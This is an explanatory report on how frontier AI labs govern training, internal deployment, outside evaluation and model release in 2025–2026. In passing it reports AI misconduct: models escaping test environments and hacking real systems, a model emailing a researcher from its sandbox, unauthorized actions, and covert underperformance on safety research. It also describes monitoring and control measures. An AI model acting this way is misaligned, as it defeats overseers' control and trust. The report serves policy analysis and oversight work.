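A framework starts with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model much more dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four, two of which cover chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of these weapons. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few leading specialists who can design new kinds. The other two thresholds cover AI systems with enough access and skill to sabotage important work, and systems that could automate research, especially research on AI itself.

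The lab tests its models for these abilities and applies the safeguards the framework specifies. For known weapons, Anthropic promises to screen requests with classifiers, grant exemptions to trusted users, continually try to defeat its own safeguards, and protect the weights from theft.

Someone then has to judge the evidence. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or deployment. They also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create similar risks. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides, according to OpenAI's *Updating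 our Preparedness Framework*.

Some thresholds are hard to measure. Anthropic considers its threshold for AI research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost (within a factor of five). It also counts a doubling in the speed of AI progress, if automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means making two normal years of progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing and algorithms that are three times as efficient:

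normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

year at double speed: 9 × 9 = 81

Anthropic only has to expect this doubling for the threshold to apply. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Because the threshold can be met by a forecast, it can apply before there is a model to test.

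### When the frameworks apply

The frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI restrict different decisions. The dates in the table are those of the versions compared.

| Framework | Before training | Before internal deployment | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Only if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Review by the company; public risk analysis can follow up to 30 days after it finds significantly greater risk | Public risk analysis of any significantly more capable model |
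| OpenAI (April 2025) | No, but safeguards during development once a model reaches a Critical threshold | Probably, for large-scale use of models that reach certain High thresholds | Safeguards once a model reaches a High threshold |

Neither company promises to show evidence before every large pretraining run. Anthropic's original 2023 policy came closest. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026, citing the risk that less careful rivals would carry on. It now promises to delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Both conditions will rarely hold if the leading American companies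 are usually within a few months of each other, as Anthropic's chief executive says.

For internal use, Anthropic's policy relies mainly on disclosure. The 30 days start when the company decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, so employees may already be using the model by then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on its review before internal deployment. But unless Anthropic is clearly in the lead, the policy doesn't specify a result that would rule out internal use.

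OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before a model with High capability is deployed. For a model with Critical capability, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the framework's cybersecurity rules probably also require safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use.

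*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison from early 2025, reports that safety frameworks generally provide for testing models during training and halting development if the safeguards are inadequate. A lab can stop a training run because of such a test, but by then it has already begun to create the model it is worried about.

### How OpenAI paused training in progress

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. As commentary on its framework had pointed out, OpenAI hadn't yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities, so it had to work out many of the details while the model was in training.

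*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and put its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI's stated reasons were the finding about Astra and a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

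Reinforcement learning can be dangerous in a way that pretraining usually isn't, because the model may run programs and use tools, so it can do damage before training is finished. In the summer of 2026, models from several companies escaped their internal test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems.

OpenAI now isolates such work more strictly from the internet and monitors all reinforcement learning that involves tools, for models above a certain capability. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about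 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls a safety case an aspiration because the way new capabilities emerge makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

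### Anthropic's decisions in November 2026

Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause followed two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 acted without authorization. In November the company announced another delay, this time without an incident.

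In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the protection of the weights and the model's alignment.

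*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, CyberScoop, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a public release, but the essay describes a six-week delay to pretraining. Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports this pause. The company also limited internal use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

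Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei describes this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

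He calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Readers on LessWrong disagreed about how much the company would be giving up. One asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and would now use its computers for post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a deception. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from work on capabilities to work on safety, which is a sacrifice in itself.

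Even if the delay is costly, it isn't yet a full checkpoint. Amodei writes that Anthropic could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The company would therefore judge its own progress, and the announcement doesn't specify what level of security or alignment would be enough. Anthropic also hasn't written the delay or the 14-day wait into its policy. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December, although Amodei hopes to formalize the new steps over time.

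### What a pretraining checkpoint could look like

Suppose a lab wants to pretrain a model with three times as much computing as its last one and methods that are three times as efficient. Its last model solved 50% of the tasks in a test of hacking ability. By extrapolating from earlier models and small trial models, the lab forecasts that the new one will solve between 60% and 85%. A risk officer who doesn't work on the project has the power to refuse the run. The lab could give the officer the following evidence:

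| Subject | What the lab can show before training | What it can't know yet |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Results of simulated break-ins, and a list of who can reach the weights | Whether the model will find a way out that human testers missed |
| Data plan | The filtering rules, and tests of small models trained with and without the removed material | Whether a much larger model can work out what is missing |
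| Forecast | Past trends, and how accurate earlier forecasts were | Which abilities will appear suddenly or only when the model has tools |
| Previous model | Tests, monitoring records and any incidents | Whether new training will produce different faults |

The officer finds that the lab's security would be good enough for a model that solves 60% of the tasks but not for one that solves 85%. Since nobody can tell which model the lab will get, it has to prepare for 85%. It can fix the security first or apply to train a smaller model. If the officer approves the run, the lab should also test snapshots during training and stop if one is more capable than forecast. Each snapshot will need a little post-training first, because a model that doesn't follow instructions may appear less capable than it is.

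This is less demanding than Janků's Centre for Future Generations paper, which calls for a guarantee of safety before development. The lab only has to show that it is ready for the most dangerous model it can reasonably expect. Amodei's two main reasons for delay, the security of the weights and the quality of alignment, fit this approach because a company can measure and improve its defenses and training methods before the next model exists.

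The previous model's behaviour is useful evidence but can mislead. Anthropic's August risk report argues that experience with earlier models makes severe, hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones it covers, but it lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale. A lab that is eager to start can also make the forecast too optimistic. If the lab has to record each forecast before training and compare it with the result afterwards, the officer can at least see whether its past forecasts were too low.

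### Why internal use needs its own checkpoint

A test before release may come too late, and it may not examine the version that employees use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how internal deployment differs from public release. Internally, companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to read private code, change experimental code and start training runs, which an outside customer's chatbot can't do.

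Employees also have more control. Some can change the model's instructions or connect it to other tools, so a malicious employee or a careless prompt could lead it to do something harmful. In some systems, one AI decides which others to use, with little human oversight. Together, the models may behave in ways that none did when tested alone.

The work itself can also carry more risk, because a company might use its best model to study detailed records of user behaviour or to design its next model. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that a misaligned model used inside an AI company could manipulate the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models did worse on some safety research without disclosing it, so a lab can't simply rely on its newest model to check the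 next one.

OpenAI has also found that tests before internal use can miss serious faults. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) describes a model that could work for long periods on open-ended problems, including the mathematics that led to the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Its persistence also gave it more opportunities to act without users' authorisation. OpenAI discovered this during a limited, monitored rollout to its own staff, and halted access.

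OpenAI then wrote new tests based on the failures and built a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions, because a single step may look harmless. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to check it. To test the monitor, the company replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. It then restored limited access. A lab should therefore start internal use with a small group under close monitoring, and decide separately whether to allow wider use.

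### Three gaps in the rules for internal use

Kwon and Casper examined the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, laws in California and New York, and a proposed federal law, as they stood in January 2026. They found three gaps that could leave internal systems without oversight.

One problem is that it is often unclear whether the rules cover internal use. The California and New York laws mention internal use but don't define key terms such as "extensively". The EU exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but research is hard to separate from ordinary business in a company whose business is AI research. The federal bill had no way to enforce its rules for systems that a company never released.

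The rules also rely on assessments at fixed times, while internal systems change continuously. A lab can fine-tune an internal model or connect it to new systems without giving it a version number. California requires quarterly summaries of internal use but doesn't define which changes require an earlier update. In the EU, the provider decides whether a change is large enough to require a new assessment.

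The last gap is in what outsiders know. Customers, researchers and journalists notice when a public product misbehaves, but they may not even know that an internal model exists. Regulators need information to begin oversight, but they can get it only through oversight. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site. This information gap is probably the hardest to close, because even a clear legal definition does little if the regulator doesn't know about the model.

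Company rules have a similar problem with scope. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with the California and EU rules, covers models deployed externally but covers those deployed internally only "in some cases". More recently, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The safeguards for internal deployment are alignment tests and close monitoring of behaviour.

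### How long should a lab wait?

A minimum waiting period would at least give testers time to test. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes a stricter version than Anthropic's. The developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of a snapshot's weights, then use that snapshot only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The auditor could use the fingerprint to check that the lab later uses the same model that it tested.

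The period would start at 10 days and could rise to 90, because some faults appear only in long tasks or when many agents work together. The developer could keep training the model in the meantime. If the wait also blocked further training, labs would have a reason to take fewer snapshots for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one snapshot early to deal with a specific incident, such as damage that another model was already causing.

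Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to research on making future models more capable, so it doesn't restrict other internal uses. The AI Futures Project has discussed a much longer lag, in which only AIs trained at least nine months earlier could do or assist AI research. This would prevent a new model from quickly speeding up the development of the next one, but it would set back a company whose lead is only a few months far more than a 14-day wait would.

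A fixed period is easy to verify, but it doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the results. A lab could find a serious fault on the third day and still start using the model on the fifteenth. The LessWrong proposal mentions waiting until the lab meets some condition instead, and a rule could require both. The tests would also need to include a small, monitored trial on realistic work. OpenAI's long-running model had already been through the company's usual tests, and more days of the same tests might not have revealed the problem.

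## Who outside the lab should check its work, and with what access?

OpenAI discovered the fault in its long-running model only after some of its employees had started using the model. Outsiders who saw only the finished product would have had even less chance of finding the fault early. Assessors' findings depend on what the lab lets them see, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to show outsiders more.

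### What each level of access can reveal

| Access | What an assessor can discover | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public service | How the product behaves, and how well its refusals and filters work | What the model could do without them, and any model the lab uses only internally |
| A version without safeguards | Dangerous abilities that the product would refuse to use | Knowledge that doesn't show in the model's answers |
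| Weights and internal activity | Hidden knowledge, signs that the model recognises tests, and the effects of fine-tuning | How training produced these traits |
| Training records and snapshots | When a fault appeared, and whether training rewarded it | Whether the lab acted on it |
| Staff and documents | Whether people follow the safety rules, and whether public statements match internal ones | Anything that nobody wrote down or will discuss |

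A lab can grant these in any combination. Reviewers can do useful work with documents alone. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the nonprofit METR, which reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether someone could fine-tune gpt-oss to a dangerous level, and recommended changes without access to the weights. But documents mainly show what a company intends. When auditors looked at the actual work on Boeing's 737 MAX, they found that people systematically failed to follow the company's written procedures.

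OpenAI has let outside groups test early snapshots before release since GPT-4, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that outsiders often saw only the final snapshot. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, argues that testing the final snapshot couldn't have caught the incident involving Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testing the model can't reveal that.

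Labs had begun to share more by early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and let it read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning the models write out before they answer.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with nearly the same access as its employees. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such access to a team of evaluators and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

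Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models).

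| Assessor | Access | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Risk assessments | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its monitors missed | Independent, subject to redaction and delay |
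| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, snapshots, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Whether models try to subvert their controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their chains of thought, selected internal tests and safety case documents | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | One report, with no results about models used only internally |
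| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal activity of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two evaluators besides METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face, which isn't yet an evaluator.

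Accenture's role is the hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's own criteria. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture, as Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out, and it conceded when announcing the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

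OpenAI's assessors have narrower tasks and less time. Apollo has six people there for four months. Transluce has a six-week pilot starting in early December, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. A fuller assessment is due to follow in early 2027.

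Two of the publication terms could keep serious problems from the public. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo's team about a problem, the team can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. A warning about something that left no record might therefore never become public, although Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm a finding. Transluce can examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish the results. Its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee could learn of a serious fault in that model without the public knowing.

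OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also allows the company to ask assessors to delay publication. A short delay is reasonable if a finding would help attackers before OpenAI can fix the problem. It is harder to justify if a model is about to be released and the finding bears on whether it should be.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the terms as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but that accord is weaker than Altman's pledge, since companies promised only to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. That comparison is fair because Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers make their models safer, and a company can benefit from such help without anyone checking its claims.

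### What METR found at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's first major assessment as an embedded evaluator, which estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, starting about two months before Anthropic announced the arrangement publicly. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and employees' use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

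They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

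Other reasonable choices in METR's analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the figure might be lower because the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

METR also guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. An outsider could have estimated a trend from the scores of released models, but judging its cause required internal information, because a company can also speed up by hiring more people or buying more chips.

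Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts, who might have read it differently, had no chance to examine it.

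By contrast, METR reported that in the pilot with four companies earlier in the year, redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. The November assessment dealt with how Anthropic improves its models, which is what competitors would most like to know. Redaction will probably be heaviest in assessments that concern the speed of research.

### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

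METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

The disagreement was about a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, a doubling in the speed of AI progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private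 figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. With the error margin METR later found for the index, nobody could reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2. A fixed threshold gives a company a reason to describe a borderline result as falling on the convenient side, and only someone who can read both versions will notice.

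METR published its review on 5 November, five days before Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Earlier, METR (2026) had reviewed the company's February risk report without being embedded, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with an updated review. So outside reviewers can influence what a lab publishes, but they cannot stop a training run or a release under either arrangement.

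### What an internal audit would add

A lab can also employ people to check its work. Internal auditors are common in banks and listed companies. The chief auditor reports directly to the board, which approves the audit plan, so the managers whose work the auditors examine don't control the findings.

Gomez and colleagues describe the evidence auditors of a frontier lab would need at each stage of an audit. When planning the audit, the auditors would read policies, board minutes and organisation charts to find out who is responsible for catastrophic risks. They would then study procedures and system documentation to judge whether the safeguards are well designed. They would use interviews, demonstrations and incident records to check whether people use the safeguards as intended. To confirm that the technical controls work, they would need logs and test results, and in some cases the model's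 weights.

Before a training run, auditors could check how the weights are protected and review the approval procedure. During internal use, they could check who has access to unreleased models and whether monitoring produces alerts that staff act on. Before release, they could test how reliable the misuse classifiers are and confirm that the right people approved the release and had the right information when they did.

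The last of these checks is the cheapest, and its findings stay valid longest, because lines of authority seldom change. It can also be misleading on its own. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had documented its risks and its procedures for handling incidents, but in 2017 attackers exploited known flaws that it hadn't fixed. Tests of the model itself give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce experts and quickly go out of date. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of one major release about every 110 days. With one audit a year, a lab would release about three models between audits:

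365 / 110 ≈ 3.3

They suggest more frequent checks for the riskiest areas, and rapid reviews lasting six to eight weeks after an incident.

An internal auditor stays longer and knows the company better than an outside assessor, and should in principle have unrestricted access. Sensitive material also stays inside the company. But the auditor is an employee, and the findings go to the board, which doesn't have to publish them. Someone who recently helped design a safeguard also shouldn't audit it, which is a problem when few people have the necessary skills.

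Gomez and colleagues think the best balance is a permanent internal audit chief who brings in outside specialists. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already agree to make someone responsible for checking how they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or a similar body, but they can choose who does the work.

### Can an assessor be independent of a lab that grants the access?

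Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from an audit after living with or dating the people involved. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has given METR.

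For the November assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person. Six people can do more, but they still have to choose a few questions and leave the rest of the company unexamined.

The possibility that Anthropic could withdraw access is more serious. A bank can't remove its supervisors when it dislikes their findings, because the law gives them the right to be there. METR needs Anthropic's permission for its next assessment, so it may hesitate to offend the company even if nobody threatens to withdraw access. METR has shown little sign of this so far, since it publicly criticized the risk report and disclosed the extent of the redactions. Neither did Anthropic much harm, though. A finding that gave the company reason to delay a major release would be a harder test of METR's independence.

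*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science of AI evaluation and the field's independence. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An assessor with no ties to the industry would be of little use if it didn't know what to look for, and many of the people who do know have worked with the labs.

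One remedy evaluators have proposed that doesn't need new laws is to publish the terms of each assessment, so that readers can judge what it might have missed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and will document its conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If several labs had to report refusals in the same way, an unusually secretive one would be easier to spot.

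Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. This would make it harder for a lab to steer assessors towards a harmless subject. It would work best if assessors also helped choose the claims, because a lab can pick ones that are easy to defend. Apollo warns that embedded evaluation may not achieve much if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

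Financial and personal ties need other measures. Labs could pay into a common fund that assigns assessors, so that no evaluator depends on the company it is judging for income. OpenAI's rules already cover conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods. These would help when people move between a lab and an evaluator, but they can't do much about friendships in such a small field.

The main reply to Gyges is that outsiders without a lab's cooperation learn very little, because they can only test the public product and read what the company publishes. METR could compare the two versions of the risk report only because Anthropic gave it the private one. If METR had refused Anthropic's terms on principle, the public would probably know less. Evaluators therefore have a good reason to accept imperfect access, as long as nobody treats them as a substitute for supervisors whom the lab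 can't dismiss.

A second reader could check the redacted evidence without giving it to competitors. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for METR's full assessment. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify not publishing the evidence, but did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

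## How should a finished model be released?

Assessors can warn a lab about a model, but the lab still decides who gets to use it. The lab can keep the model to itself, release everything, or do something in between. The more it releases, the more outsiders can study and build on the model, and the less the lab can do if something goes wrong.

### From no release to full openness

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six ways to release a model. The fourth is through an API, which lets customers' own software send requests to the model.

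| Release | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and they may not know the model exists | Monitor, change or withdraw it freely | Models that labs use only internally |
| Staged | Smaller versions first, or access for a few users first | Stop before the next step | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or app | Monitor requests, block users, change the model or shut it down | ChatGPT |
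| API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | The same, and limit how many requests each customer makes | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights | Publish a better version, but not monitor, change or recall existing copies | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Fully open | The weights, training data and code | The same as for a downloadable model, but others can also rebuild it | Olmo 3 |

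A developer loses the most control over a model when people can download its weights. Until then, a developer that has misjudged the model can still correct the mistake.

Staged release is a process rather than a level of access, and each stage uses one of the other release methods. After publishing the weights of a small model, a developer can still withhold the larger one but can't recall the weights it has already published.

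Developers can also limit a release to approved users. Solaiman considers this unreliable for downloadable models, because an approved user can pass the files on. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

### Using a model without having a copy

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that developers should let people use a powerful model without giving them enough information to copy or alter it. The paper compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms in a building. The developer needs controls on use, such as checking who the users are and what they ask for, and controls on modification, because otherwise users could remove the controls on use.

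Some biology laboratories already work this way. They make DNA to order, screen each request for dangerous sequences, and send the customer the DNA but not the machine that makes it. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-3 in 2020. Approved users could access the model through an API, and they needed permission for the products they built on it.

Shevlane mainly argues that a developer can't make a dual-use model safe by publishing only part of it. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate replies. The model was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online had the full chatbot with no restrictions.

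Hosting a model also lets the developer change its decisions about access later, which is valuable because the harm from a new model is hard to forecast. But structured access depends on controls that users may get around, and that someone who steals the weights escapes completely.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion weights, and OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it was withholding the full model because people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and phishing. It published a much smaller version instead, and in May it formally adopted staged release.

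| Date in 2019 | Weights in the version released | Situation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | OpenAI withholds the larger versions |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI shares the two largest versions with selected partners |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups have told OpenAI that they replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Other developers have published larger models |

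OpenAI knew from the beginning that others could reproduce its work. It hoped to limit how many did so at first, and to give researchers time to discuss what they should publish. But according to CSET, an independent researcher announced that he had replicated the model and intended to publish it in defiance of OpenAI.

OpenAI used the time between stages of GPT-2's release to gather evidence. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI cited the small final increase, 0.19 points compared with 0.65 for the step before, as a reason to release the full model. Other findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised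 about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone.

OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" by November, though it acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. In *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (2026), the computer scientist David Bau compared the withholding of GPT-2 with Anthropic's decision on Mythos. He wrote that withholding GPT-2 had felt like theatre, because the model turned out to be fine and OpenAI had nothing at stake. That is easier to say in hindsight, but several groups were able to replicate the model within six months, so the delay can't have protected the public for long. Its main benefit was practice in making a release decision from evidence.

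### Claude Mythos in 2026

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview for a more concrete reason, its skill at hacking. Bau recounts that, in a test, the model broke out of its isolated environment, reached the internet and emailed a researcher. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave it to a small group of organisations instead of releasing it. Willison (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that this program was meant to give the software industry time to prepare.

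About 50 partners used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

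Anthropic then widened access in several steps, with one interruption:

| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Anthropic extends Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public gets Claude Fable 5, and Glasswing partners get Claude Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws both models after a US government order |
| 26 June to 1 July | Mythos 5 returns for some US organisations, then Fable 5 for everyone |
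| October | More vetted security teams can use models with reduced safeguards |
| November | Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted security teams and life scientists |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. With Fable, classifiers flag requests about hacking, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions and conceded that the classifiers would flag some harmless questions.

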